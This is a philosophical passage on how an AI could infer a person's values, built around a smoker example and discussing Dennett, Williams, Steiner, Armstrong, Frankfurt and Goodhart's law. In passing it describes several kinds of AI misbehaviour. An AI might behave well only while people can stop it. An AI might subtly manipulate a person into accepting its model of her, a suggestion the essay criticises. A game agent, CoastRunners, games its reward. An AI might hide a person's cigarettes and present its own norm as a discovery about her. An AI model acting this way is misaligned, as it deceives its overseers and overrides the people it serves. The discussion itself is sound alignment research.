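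Dennett explained what makes a pattern real with a picture of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, but random errors make some dots the wrong color. Copying the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code can describe the stripes and list the exceptions in about 730 bits. If half are wrong, the description saves nothing and the pattern is gone. For Dennett, a pattern exists whenever some description is shorter than the full copy, whether or not anyone has found it. The pattern is therefore a fact about the data, and Dennett's criterion is close to the predictive score that Steiner uses for preferences.

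The same data can contain more than one pattern. Suppose Jones sees an array of dots as simple stripes with many errors, while Brown finds some order in what Jones calls noise, so his description is more complicated but makes fewer mistakes. If both bet on the next dot and allow for their own error rates, both can get rich. Brown may say that his pattern is the real one, and Jones may answer that his own takes much less work and is just as profitable.

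Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but Brown's interpretation predicts that she will kill herself and Jones's does not. If she does, Jones can count it as one of the errors he allowed for, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Over the long run, each man might be right in some of these cases, with no pattern that would help either improve his interpretation. Dennett held that there could then be no deeper fact about which interpretation described Ella's real beliefs. Brown and Jones would disagree about which parts of her behaviour were noise, and the choice between their interpretations would rest on what he called "idiosyncratic pragmatic grounds".

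Davidson had taken a milder view, comparing rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought the analogy was flawed, because Brown and Jones make different predictions about matters of life and death. Armstrong's critic Veedrac used temperature in much the same way, and Dennett's reply applies there too, because the models of the smoker differ on whether she is better off without cigarettes.

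In a footnote, Dennett describes a case even closer to hers. Two people agree on everything a machine will do, but they interpret it as running different programs, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett says the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

Dennett thought that some interpretations are better than others. Someone who insists that Ella wanted to live might have to claim that a fantasy made her mistake the bullets in the gun for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then invent a cause for the fantasy. An interpretation that needs enough excuses of this kind is wrong. Dennett also showed only that two good interpretations *could* remain tied forever. He admitted that in many cases one of them may eventually fit new evidence better, and he gave no example of a real person for whom this will never happen. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes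 a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as containing a pattern. If the system really contains the pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation. This test may rule out the interpretation involving chocolates, but it seems unlikely to separate two models of the smoker that are both short.

Some alignment researchers hope that independent learners will settle the matter. Their hypothesis, often called the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that very different minds studying the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts, perhaps including a concept of human values. Dennett gives some support for this, since he thought that systems under pressure to work well tend to discover the same good rules. If several AI systems did converge on one concept of human values, this would be evidence that the concept picks out a real and useful pattern rather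 than a quirk of one system. However, Dennett also thought that creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that we miss, so agreement may only show that the learners are alike. Systems that learn from human writing would absorb the normative assumptions of the people who wrote it, so their agreement would be far from independent. They might also converge on a concept that is as unclear about the smoker as the ordinary English word "want". It would be more impressive if learners with different data, designs and purposes all classified her craving as a bias, since that would suggest that the classification is useful for many purposes. But an AI whose only goal was to predict her could accept the classification and still have no reason to help her quit.

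### Reasonableness as the constraint

The other way to reduce the number of models is to require more of the interpretation. Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, begins with simple cases such as a thermostat. The metal strip inside it represents the temperature of the room because its function is to bend in particular ways at particular temperatures. Williams thinks perceptions get their content in roughly this way, but most beliefs and desires can't. A person can want world peace and not get it, though nothing inside her has malfunctioned. Williams therefore adds a basic ingredient to the theory, normative facts about which beliefs a person's evidence justifies and which actions her beliefs and desires justify. On this view, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes her most rational.

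Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, states the rule more exactly. Given a person's evidence and her dispositions to act, the correct interpretation is the most rational one within a range suited to how her mind works, which might be more like a language or more like a map. The rule excludes twisted interpretations without a separate principle about natural properties. Suppose an interpreter assigns bizarre meanings to all of Sally's concepts, chosen so that her thoughts are still true in the same circumstances. Sally would then be explaining what she sees by properties that can't explain anything, so she would be less responsive to reasons than on the ordinary interpretation.

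If the rule is based only on whether the smoker's actions make sense given her beliefs and desires, it favours the model in which she likes an occasional cigarette. That model makes her rational every evening, while the craving model implies that she makes nine mistakes. A rule that favours the most rational interpretation will tend to treat mistakes as rational choices. Her talk of quitting need not change the result, since it can be rational to tell friends what they expect to hear.

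One could avoid this result by also asking which desires are reasonable in themselves. In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, David Chalmers reads Williams as partly taking this approach. Chalmers distinguishes structural rationality, such as coherence and choosing means to one's ends, from substantive rationality, and says that Williams includes both morality and good inference from evidence in the latter. If it is unreasonable to risk one's health for a cigarette, the craving model becomes more plausible because it gives the smoker a more reasonable desire, although it also makes nine of her acts unreasonable. But the interpreter then needs to know how much a person in her position ought to care about her health before he can find out how much she does care.

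Anyone who hopes that rules of interpretation will reveal true values faces a dilemma. Rules about coherence, prediction and naturalness need few assumptions about what is worth wanting, but several models of the smoker satisfy them. To select one model, the rules must include assumptions about what it is reasonable to want. An interpreter who uses such rules supplies part of the answer himself, rather than inferring her values from the facts about her alone.

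Chalmers doubts that the stronger rules belong in a theory of interpretation. We can easily imagine and make sense of a completely amoral person, because his beliefs and desires may fit together well. It is much harder to imagine someone who rejects the simplest deductions or never takes the means to his ends. Chalmers infers that such coherence matters far more than morality to how we think about agents. He would solve the bubble puzzle with perception instead. A person who can see that two things are a metre apart can think of something 200 metres away, beyond what she can see, and this thought would get its content from perception. Williams replies that the function of a perception may not distinguish real distances from deviant ones that match them everywhere the person and her ancestors have lived. If Chalmers is right, interpreters need fewer norms to fix what a person's thoughts are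 about, but they would still not know whether the smoker's craving is one of her goals.

Philosophers who share Williams's general approach also disagree about the norm. Siantonas (2023) bases a theory on what people are best disposed to know, concentrating on belief and leaving action aside. We might use such a standard to judge whether the smoker knows the risks, but it isn't obvious that we could use it to judge how much she minds them.

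### If the norms are objective

A realist can accept that interpretation needs norms but deny that this makes values depend on the interpreter. Scientists also use norms when they prefer a simple theory to a contrived one, and nobody concludes that the planets' orbits depend on the scientists' preferences. If there are facts about what it is reasonable to want, then those facts and the physical facts about the smoker may together determine a correct interpretation of her, whoever does the interpreting. On this view, when two interpreters disagree about whether a cigarette is worth the risk, at least one of them is mistaken. Williams's theory has this form, since it treats normative facts as part of what makes an interpretation correct. Davidson's phrase about the interpreter's own lights would then describe only how we have to look for the norms.

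This reply is coherent, and the dilemma does not refute it. Someone who accepts objective norms of this kind can believe in a privileged model. But the model would be of little use to AI builders unless they already knew the norms, which they could not learn by studying the smoker. Chalmers raises a related difficulty. To explain the mind in purely natural terms, Williams needs to describe what makes people rational without using normative words, and Chalmers isn't sure that such a description exists.

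Objective norms might also fail to select one interpretation. Infante and colleagues' SuperReasoner knew everything about cake and fruit but still had no formula for weighing enjoyment against health. If the true norms permit a range of weights, they also permit a range of interpretations. The smoker's desires are then indeterminate within that range, as Lewis said they would be whenever several schemes tie.

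Interpretation by such norms might also overrule unusual people. Lewis answered that the presumption in favour of sensible desires gives way when a person's words and actions count clearly against it. A man who smokes forty cigarettes a day, enjoys every one and says he would rather die at sixty than stop does prefer smoking, however unwise that may be. The evidence about the smoker in the earlier example points both ways, so the interpretation would depend on the norm. An AI that followed the norm would conclude that she prefers health because health is the more reasonable thing to want. It would then hide her cigarettes and report this preference as something it had discovered about her, even though it came from the norm.

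## Letting people's views on how they should be modelled decide

If an interpreter needs norms to choose between models of the smoker, he could use hers instead of his own. Steiner proposes something similar. He thinks that choosing a human model should mean learning how people want to be modelled, which *Goodhart: Endgame* contrasts with deriving a model from principles that make no reference to humans. An AI would therefore have to learn people's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how to infer, model, endorse or combine their preferences. The smoker expresses one when she says that nobody should count her cravings as what she wants.

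### Dancing and sugar

Steiner likes dancing and the taste of sugar, but he pictures himself differently in the two cases. He sees dancing as one of the activities that fill his day, like playing computer games or taking the bus, and tasting sugar as a brief sensation, like touching sandpaper. To use invented numbers, suppose a model that deals only in sensations gives him 3 points for each minute of tasting sugar and 2 for each minute of dancing. Over a three-hour evening, sugar scores 540 and dancing 360, so an AI that relied on this model would keep him at home eating sugar every night, though he finds it obvious that he shouldn't live like that.

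Steiner accepts that one can describe his reluctance with a more detailed model, in which he prefers a varied week to a week of sugar, or as a view about how to combine two separate preferences. But he doesn't want an AI to use the most detailed model it can build, because such a model would lead to conclusions like "whatever he did is what he wanted" or "he wants to follow the laws of physics". The AI has to stop at some level of detail, and Steiner wants his own opinion about the right level to count before the AI compares any plans.

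The level of description matters more as technology improves. In the discussion under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner compares wanting to be healthy with wanting one's organs to stay in a particular state. Today, people with either wish would make much the same choices. If doctors could replace most of the body with machinery, someone who wanted to be healthy might accept, while someone who wanted her organs to stay as they are would refuse.

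In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner treats a meta-preference as an ordinary preference with an unusual subject, which need not be a rule stored in the head. A smoker who says she wants to quit might mean that she would take a pill that stopped her from smoking. She might mean that she has certain feelings about quitting and talks in certain ways. Or she might mean that, if she were training a powerful AI, she would try to change its code so that it didn't count smoking among her real preferences. Steiner thinks these share a pattern but no essence. On this view, one has to infer a meta-preference from what a person does and thinks, as with any other preference.

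### From partial preferences to a utility function

Armstrong's research agenda sets out a procedure that also relies heavily on meta-preferences. The procedure takes one person at roughly one time and is meant to produce a single utility function for her.

The procedure starts from *partial preferences*. To form one, a person compares two situations in their own mental model that differ in one respect, and ignores everything else. Armstrong's examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. He looks for these comparisons in people's thinking because he and Mindermann had shown that behaviour can't determine preferences. He acknowledges that treating such comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption.

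At any moment a person has only a few comparisons in mind, so the AI must also work out what she would think if someone asked her. But questions can create preferences, especially in a long conversation with a questioner who wants a particular answer. Armstrong therefore relies on *one-step hypotheticals*, short questions that don't take the person far from her ordinary state of mind. Asking the smoker whether she would like a cigarette after a bad day would qualify, but an hour of argument about the value of pleasure would not.

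Each comparison is weighted by how strongly the person feels about it. Armstrong gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, even when she is certain of them, because her concepts may not apply there. He also corrects for false beliefs. If she wants to date someone only because she wrongly believes it would make her happy and respected, the AI keeps her wishes for happiness and respect but steers her away from the relationship. Software then groups similar comparisons and extends them to situations she has never considered. Where comparisons conflict, the AI adds them up by weight to look for a compromise. Armstrong thinks one usually exists. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

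*Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot's preference for a cube being in the right bin over the wrong bin has weight 20. Its preferences for the right bin over the floor and for the floor over the wrong bin each have weight 12. These weights are inconsistent, since the last two imply a gap of 24 between the right bin and the wrong one.

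*Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* gives a rule for resolving this. The rule chooses the utilities that minimise the sum of w(w − g)², where w is the weight of a comparison and g is the gap between its two outcomes in the final utility function. The weight appears twice because it represents both how much better one outcome is and how important it is to respect the comparison. If the floor is worth 0, the right bin x and the wrong bin −x, the AI has to minimise 20(20 − 2x)² + 24(12 − x)², which gives x = 10.46. The total gap between the right and wrong bins is then 20.92, which lies between the 20 and the 24 that the robot's own answers imply.

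The robot also has meta-preferences, including one with weight 1 that it should care about cubes and eggs equally. This meta-preference moves each weight by 1 towards equality, as the table below shows. The final row gives the result of the same formula before and after the change.

| Comparison | Cubes, before | Eggs, before | Cubes, after | Eggs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 | 19 | 18 |
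| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Utility of the right bin | 10.46 | 8.60 | 9.84 | 9.22 |

The robot wanted equality but got only part of it, because a weight of 1 was too small to close a gap of 3 from both sides. Another meta-preference, with weight 2, is that only the bins should matter. It completely removes two weak preferences about the conveyor belt, whose weights are 2 and 1. Removing them also corrects a fault in the synthesis, which had given some eggs on the belt a positive value that makes no sense. The method had introduced this fault by setting the average value of eggs on the belt equal to that of eggs elsewhere, because the robot had never compared the two groups.

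By the same arithmetic, if the smoker's craving had weight 5 and her wish to disregard it had weight 2, the craving would keep a weight of 3. *Learning (meta-)preferences* uses a stricter rule, under which something counts as a bias only if the person endorses calling it one, and higher-order preferences always take precedence. Her wish to disregard the craving would then remove it altogether. But some form of weighting might be better, according to the post, since a desire to avoid procrastination is good unless it reduces imagination too much.

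The final numbers depend on such choices. If the robot's weights measured only how much better one outcome is than another, and every comparison were equally important, x would be 10.67 instead of 10.46. Armstrong hopes that most of the choices in his procedure will matter as little as this one. The choice between weighting the smoker's meta-preference and always obeying it matters much more, because it could determine whether the AI buys her cigarettes.

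### Where Armstrong and Steiner differ

Armstrong wants the synthesis to end in a utility function because he thinks it is stable. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he argued that anyone without one loses value pointlessly, and that people will be pushed towards having one as they gain more control over their own minds. He would rather choose a stable synthesis now than let preferences drift. One reader of the agenda agreed that some formal synthesis is necessary but doubted that it should take the form of a utility function.

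Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* criticises the agenda's method, comparing it to early work on image recognition, in which researchers designed features by hand. That approach later lost out to much larger models with few hand-designed parts. He thinks Armstrong is working out the details of the synthesis before anyone has done the basic research it depends on. He would prefer to find out first how an AI could learn the ways people model each other, and let those details follow from that.

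He also distrusts what people say about meta-reasoning, because their recommendations would often be disastrous if an AI followed them. Armstrong's procedure collects many separate judgements from a person, and Steiner thinks it lacks an explicit model of her that could keep them consistent. The complaint is reasonable, but it also raises a problem for his own proposal. If the smoker is an unreliable source on how to model her, an AI must correct what she says, which requires already having a model of her.

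### The circle

Suppose two AIs ask the smoker how she wants to be modelled, and she says "ignore my cravings". The first AI starts with the craving model, which takes her regrets at breakfast as sincere. It infers that she wants it to treat her cravings as errors, and this meta-preference supports the craving model. The second AI starts with the model in which she is insincere. It interprets her answer as more of the talk that her friends expect, and concludes that she has no such meta-preference. Each AI becomes more confident in the model it started with.

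Evidence can break this particular circle. If someone privately offered her a pill that permanently removed the craving, and she took it, the second AI would struggle to explain this by her wish to impress her friends. But she might take the pill at breakfast and flush the rest down the toilet in the evening. The two AIs would then disagree about which act expressed her real view of herself, as they did about the cigarettes.

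*Goodhart: Endgame* admits that the proposal is self-referential and calls this acceptable. Steiner thinks people need no deep justification for wanting an AI to reason about them in a particular way. The circularity would invalidate a proof that one model is correct, but he isn't offering such a proof. A process that relies on its own earlier results can still improve them, as when people used crude thermometers to build better ones. But that worked because thermometers of different designs came to agree, and the two AIs may never agree.

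Steiner also admits that where a value-learning AI ends up depends on where it starts, and he thinks some of this dependence is essential. The AI has to begin with the idea that it should learn the values of humans and not, say, those of evolution. An AI that was studying something else could not acquire that idea, however much it learned about human meta-preferences.

The outcome can depend heavily on the rule for revising the model. Suppose an AI gives the smoker's morning self a share t of the say about how to model her, and her evening self the rest. The morning self thinks its share should be 0.9, while the evening self thinks the morning self's share should be 0.2. If the AI averages these opinions by their current shares, the new share is 0.9t + 0.2(1 − t). Repeating this always leads to a share of about 0.67, whatever the starting value. But if the AI adopts the share preferred by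 whichever self has more than half the say, a start of 0.6 leads to 0.9 and a start of 0.4 leads to 0.2. Averaging removes the dependence on the initial shares, but someone still has to choose averaging as the rule. Armstrong's agenda lets a person's views about the synthesis change the synthesis, but it first combines those views by its standard method, even if they are objections to that method.

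A good method should, however, be sensitive to the person's own starting point. In his talk, Steiner compares someone who keeps changing herself according to her meta-preferences to water flowing downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, meaning that she stays recognisably human and perhaps becomes a little more consistent. Or it may run down to the ocean, meaning that she ends up like many other minds that started out different, with nothing left of her origin. He isn't sure the comparison is right, because people also change in sudden jumps, which makes it hard to say what counts as nearby.

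Armstrong has the same worry about *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which a person has revised her preferences until they agree with her meta-preferences. He told the Future of Life Institute that very simple preferences reach this state easily, so aiming for it risks throwing away most of what people care about. The smoker, for example, could reach it by caring only about her lungs. He intends his messier synthesis to keep more of her original preferences.

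### Whether the higher desire should win

The smoker's wish not to be moved by her craving is what philosophers call a higher-order desire. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt made such desires central to his account of what a person is. He described two addicts who each want both to take the drug and to abstain. The unwilling addict also wants his desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. By forming this second-order desire, he identifies himself with the desire to abstain, so when he takes the drug, a force that is in a sense not his own moves him. The other addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no view about which desire should win.

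If Frankfurt is right, an AI could learn what the smoker really wants by finding out which desire she identifies with. If she is an unwilling addict, the craving model would be correct. If she is a wanton, she identifies with neither desire, so the AI could not settle the question this way.

Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that second-order desires are themselves just desires, and that Frankfurt had not explained why they should have any special authority. The smoker might also wish that her disapproval of smoking had less hold over her, perhaps because she thinks it comes from a puritanical upbringing. This third-order desire opposes her second-order one, and the idea of a higher order gives no reason to stop at any particular level. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to a desire, but then what matters is the commitment rather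 than the level at which it occurs.

Watson instead distinguished what a person values from what she merely desires. He pointed out that people usually ask themselves which action is most worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to have. An AI could look for the smoker's judgement that health is worth more than a cigarette, without referring to higher-order desires. However, it would need to tell a judgement of value from a strong wish, and decide what to do when her judgements differ between morning and evening.

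The weights in Armstrong's agenda partly answer Watson's objection. A meta-preference does not automatically override the preferences below it, so a vague wish to follow some formal standard need not outweigh strong love for a particular person. But the weights only measure how strongly someone feels, and it is not obvious why a strong feeling should have more authority at a higher level than at a lower one.

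### How much self-assessments vary

People's views about themselves vary, which makes them a less reliable guide. Armstrong and Mindermann cite several findings that show this. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People in the same culture disagree about which answers to the Allais paradox are rational, and some changed their minds when researchers argued for one side. The order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. People also have blind spots about their own biases.

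Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people's backgrounds, and how someone presents the issue to them, always influence how they divide a person's behaviour into goals and errors. They think this rules out simply adopting the person's own assessment. For example, the smoker might call her craving a disease after watching a documentary about lung cancer, and one of life's small pleasures after an evening with her friends.

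These findings are strong evidence against treating a single answer as final, but some are bigger problems for Steiner's proposal than others. If Americans and Indians explain behaviour differently, they may also want AI systems to model them differently, and a system that learned from each person could respect that. Someone who changes her mind about the Allais paradox after hearing an argument may have learned something. The effect of question order is a bigger problem, since hardly anyone would want the order of questions to decide what an AI does for them.

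People want some changes of mind. *Conditional meta-preferences* notes that many meta-preferences depend on a condition, such as wanting to accept a philosophical position if someone gives a very convincing argument for it. These conditions make the meta-preferences hard to use in Armstrong's procedure. If the AI follows the condition, it may have to imagine the smoker listening to long arguments, and different arguments might convince her of opposite things. One-step hypotheticals exclude such arguments, but also much of what she would call thinking it over.

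### Letting people check the model

Researchers can also show people a description of their values and ask whether it is right. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. It summarised what each participant thought was important in such a situation, and the participant could correct the summary. Participants then judged whether people who moved from one of these values to another had become wiser. The researchers combined the judgements into a *moral graph*, whose links run from values to ones judged wiser. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out as the wisest.

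This shows that people can take part in such a process and accept its results, but it is weaker evidence that the summaries were the right models of them. People tend to accept vague and flattering descriptions of themselves, and a participant who approved one summary might also have approved a quite different one. A harder test would be to ask each participant to choose between two accounts that disagree about which of her choices were mistakes, with the order reversed for half the participants, and to ask again a month later.

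A reader of Steiner's comments on the agenda suggested a procedure that comes closer to this. The AI would find every reasonable way of extending what it has learned about a person, construct examples where these give different results, and question her about them until few possibilities remained. It could ask the smoker about one pill that removed only the craving and another that removed only the pleasure. Steiner doubted that this would work for decisions about the distant future, because people give contradictory answers to questions they have barely thought about. This problem seems much less serious for questions about cigarettes.

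People may also reject a correct description because a machine produced it. Armstrong expects that if an AI announces "this is what you really prefer", most of us will answer "no!". He suggests involving the person in constructing the description, so that she accepts it more readily, and adds that if the synthesis seemed safe enough, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate her into accepting it. Another reader asked why the AI shouldn't just let her revise it. Manipulation would also make her approval worthless as a check on the model, because an AI that can get the smoker to approve of its model could probably get her to approve of a different one.

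### What endorsement can settle

Asking people how they want to be modelled rules out some models. Hardly anyone would accept a model in which they want to spend their life eating sugar, or one in which they want whatever they happen to do. But using their refusal to reject a model requires an assumption about how to interpret it. In the flipped model from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the smoker habitually picks the worse option, so her protests against the model are more of her mistakes. Ruling that model out requires assuming that people who speak calmly and privately about themselves usually mean what they say. I think almost everyone would grant this assumption, but it is normative, and her endorsement can't establish it.

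How many models remain after that depends on the person. If the smoker calls her craving an error in the evening as well as the morning, after hearing both sides, and takes the pill when nobody is watching, an AI that serves her has little reason to use any other model. If her verdict changes with the hour, at least two models remain, and her meta-preferences conflict too. She might also reject every model a machine offers her, which would leave none. Even in the first case, her consistent support would not make the craving model privileged, because the modeller would still have to decide that her support is what counts.

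## Goodhart's law as divergence between acceptable models

When two models of the smoker pass every test, an AI that serves her might pick one and optimise as hard as it can for the values that model gives her. How much she loses by the other model's standard depends on how hard the AI optimises and on where the models differ. Researchers usually discuss such losses as cases of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. The law now covers any proxy that people optimise in place of what they want. Steiner's example is a school system that wants pupils to get a general education and judges schools by a test of 100 questions. Test scores used to correlate with knowledge, but the schools respond by teaching only those 100 answers.

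### Four ways a proxy can fail

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. V stands for the true goal and U for the proxy.

In the *regressional* case, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, U = V + X. Choosing the option with the highest U selects partly for high V and partly for high X, so V will usually be lower than U. Height helps in basketball, but the best player when Garrabrant wrote was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Garrabrant considers this the mildest of the four mechanisms and the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the proxy differs from the goal. If nothing else is wrong, one should still choose the option with the highest U.

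The *extremal* mechanism operates when very high values of the proxy occur only in unusual circumstances, where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces and would have struggled to play basketball. In Garrabrant's mathematical sketch, a proxy U and a goal V are correlated, but the possible options are bounded. Suppose V is typically 0.8 times U, and no option can lie more than 5 units from the point where both are zero. A modest search for high U might find an option with U at 3 and V at about 2.4. When U is 4.8, V can't exceed 1.4, and at U's maximum of 5, V must be zero.

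*Causal* failures occur when U and V are correlated because V causes U, or because something else causes both. Raising U by other means then doesn't change V. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball. This failure arises only when people intervene to change the proxy, so a coach who picks tall players from those available avoids it.

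In the *adversarial* case, another agent has a goal W that competes with V for resources. If this agent knows that high U earns a reward, it has a reason to make high U coincide with high W. For example, players who hope for a professional contract may lie about their height. Garrabrant thinks an AI could do something similar by behaving well while people can stop it.

### Why the law seems to doom value learning

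Whatever an AI learns about human values is a proxy for them, so it is vulnerable to all four mechanisms. Better learning makes the proxy more accurate, but a powerful enough optimiser may still find its remaining errors. Nobody can find these errors by comparing the proxy with V, because V is what the AI has yet to learn. *Goodhart: Endgame* describes human values, on this view, as an almost infinitely hard target that it is bad to miss. Steiner calls this view *Absolute Goodhart* because it measures an AI's values against fixed true values.

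*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a strong version of the law. It claims that under strong optimisation, the developers' utility plausibly ends up falling, perhaps without limit, as the proxy rises, and that nobody can tell in advance where the decline will begin.

A slightly wrong model of someone's values is not always disastrous, however. Suppose an AI divides a fixed budget between a woman's health, friendships and pleasures, each with diminishing returns. Her utility is the sum of the logarithms of the three shares, weighted by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the best division gives each good a share equal to its weight. If the AI thinks the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, she loses 0.03 units of utility, equivalent to a 3% cut in the budget. If it gives health, friendship and pleasure weights of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, she loses 0.88 units, equivalent to a 59% cut. If it gives pleasure no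 weight, her loss is infinite.

In this example, the AI can misjudge the weights somewhat without doing much harm, but it does great harm if it leaves out something the smoker values. This happens whenever a modeller classifies her whole desire for something as a bias. If her pleasure in a cigarette has no weight under the craving model, an AI that optimises hard for that model will sacrifice all of that pleasure for the slightest gain in health.

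The pessimistic argument also assumes something about which goals could be the true one. *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that should produce nails but maximises the number of pieces of metal. Suppose it makes 1,000 pieces, of which ten are real nails. It scores 10 if the true goal is the number of nails, but 1,990 if the true goal is a mirror image, twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. The two goals differ from the proxy by the same amount in opposite directions, so someone who thought them equally likely would expect a true score of 1,000 and have no reason to fear disappointment. People who appeal to Goodhart's law have already ruled out the mirror-image goal. They are surely right, but they are relying on a view about human values, much like someone who rules out the model in which the smoker habitually picks the worse option.

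### One model against the others

Steiner keeps Garrabrant's mechanisms but replaces the proxy with one model of a person's values, and the true values with other models, especially those that people find obvious when they reason in words. He uses the term *Relative Goodhart* for the ways in which optimising for one model can produce results that are bad according to other reasonable models. The following cases apply his substitution to the smoker and are a reconstruction, not Steiner's own list.

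In the extremal mechanism, models that score everyday situations alike diverge in extreme ones. In one model, the smoker values evenings without craving, and in another, she values evenings she can enjoy. On most evenings the two go together, because craving spoils her enjoyment. An AI that pursued only the absence of craving could sedate her every evening. The first model would give these evenings its highest score, and the second would give them one of its lowest. Her past behaviour may fit both models equally well, because she has never had to choose whether to be sedated every night.

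In a causal example, a model in which she wants mornings without regret usually agrees with one in which she wants not to smoke, because smoking causes her regret at breakfast. But an AI could also reduce the regret with a drug, or by persuading her that smoking is nothing to be ashamed of, and she might then smoke more. Steiner points out a related problem when one model is a more detailed version of another. If a coarse model includes "dinner with friends" and a detailed one includes every taste and sensation, an AI could alter the sensations without changing anything the coarse model represents.

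The adversarial mechanism requires a third party. If a tobacco company learns that the smoker's AI infers her wishes from what she buys in the evening, it might advertise to her just after work, when she is most likely to give in. The extra cigarettes would be wishes fulfilled according to the model based on her purchases, but losses according to a model based on her calm statements. An AI that was only searching for good options might never find the worst disagreements between these models, but the company has a reason to look for them.

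### How far apart two models drift

The regressional mechanism is the easiest to calculate. Suppose models A and B of the same person share a component S, and each adds its own independent noise, so that A = S + X and B = S + Y. S, X and Y each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An AI considers 1,000 options and picks the one with the highest score under A.

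A's scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the chosen option scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 on A. The covariance between A and B is 1, half of A's variance, so the option's expected score on B is half its score on A, or about 2.3.

| Number of options | Average score of A's favourite on A | Average score of the same option on B |
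|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The gap between the models widens as the AI searches through more options, but B's score also keeps rising. By B's standard, A's favourite out of 1,000 options is only half as good as the best one, but far better than a random option, which would score 0 on average. B rates A's favourite below that average only about 3% of the time. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* starts from a similar objection to the usual fears about proxies. In the simplest formal model, where two quantities are jointly normal and positively correlated, optimising one as hard as possible keeps improving the other.

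A reader made the related point to Steiner that an AI that overestimates its top-rated option may still have picked the right one. If every evaluation is equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is the best choice. Steiner agreed but said the noise usually varies. Models fitted to the same data tend to agree close to the data and can diverge sharply far from it.

Suppose that 500 of the options are familiar, with noise as before, and the other 500 are strange, with three times the spread in A's noise. Ranked by A, the best familiar option scores about 4.3 on A and 2.1 on B, while the best strange one scores about 9.6 on A but only 1.0 on B. The AI will almost always choose the strange one, so it will do about half as well on B as it would have with only the familiar options.

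Noise does even more damage if it has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the probability that X exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1, while S and Y stay normal. The option that scores highest on A out of 1,000 will typically score about 38 on A, but its average score on B is only 0.08. With a million options, the average score on B falls to about 0.003, which is barely better than choosing at random. When the noise is normal, an extreme score on A most likely comes from a fairly high S together with a fairly high X. A single enormous X is a far likelier explanation when X has a heavy tail, so a high score on A is almost no evidence about S.

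In that example, optimising for A is useless by B's standard but does no harm. It would do harm if the enormous values of X occurred mostly among options that score badly under B. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi's *On the strength of Goodhart's law* describes earlier attempts to distinguish cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from cases where doing so harms that goal, and treats causality as a central question in this work. For models of people, much depends on how scores behave far from any evidence. If a model limits how good anything can be, its noise can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. But such a model can still give its highest score to an option that scores badly under every other model, as in the example of the sedated evenings.

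### When the two forms of the law agree

A well-known example of Goodhart's law in AI comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI trained an AI to play it, using the game's score as the reward. The AI learned to score highly by driving in a circle and repeatedly picking up the same three power-ups. Its boat crashed into things, caught fire and never finished the race.

It seems natural to say that the programmers truly wanted the boat to win and that the score was a bad proxy. Relative Goodhart leads to the same conclusion, because every acceptable model treats the programmers as people who wanted to win the race and were mistaken about what the AI would do. A model in which they wanted a burning boat is possible, and the fact that they wrote the reward function is even some evidence for it, but it is not an acceptable model. Their preference for winning is as clear as the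 dolphin trainers' preference for a clean pool. Since the acceptable models agree on what the programmers wanted, calling this their true values causes no confusion.

In *Breakout*, a player knocks out rows of bricks with a ball, and the score works well as a proxy for what people want. An AI that maximises the score learns clever tricks and plays extremely well. The proxy is imperfect, because bricks further back are worth more points, so the AI tends to aim for them first even if the people watching would rather it finished the round quickly. People also wouldn't want an AI to rearrange the universe to improve its score. But nothing the AI can do within the game leads to a result that any acceptable model rates as terrible. Steiner attributes the success to the small range of options as well as the reward function, and doubts that it can be repeated with an AI that acts in the real world.

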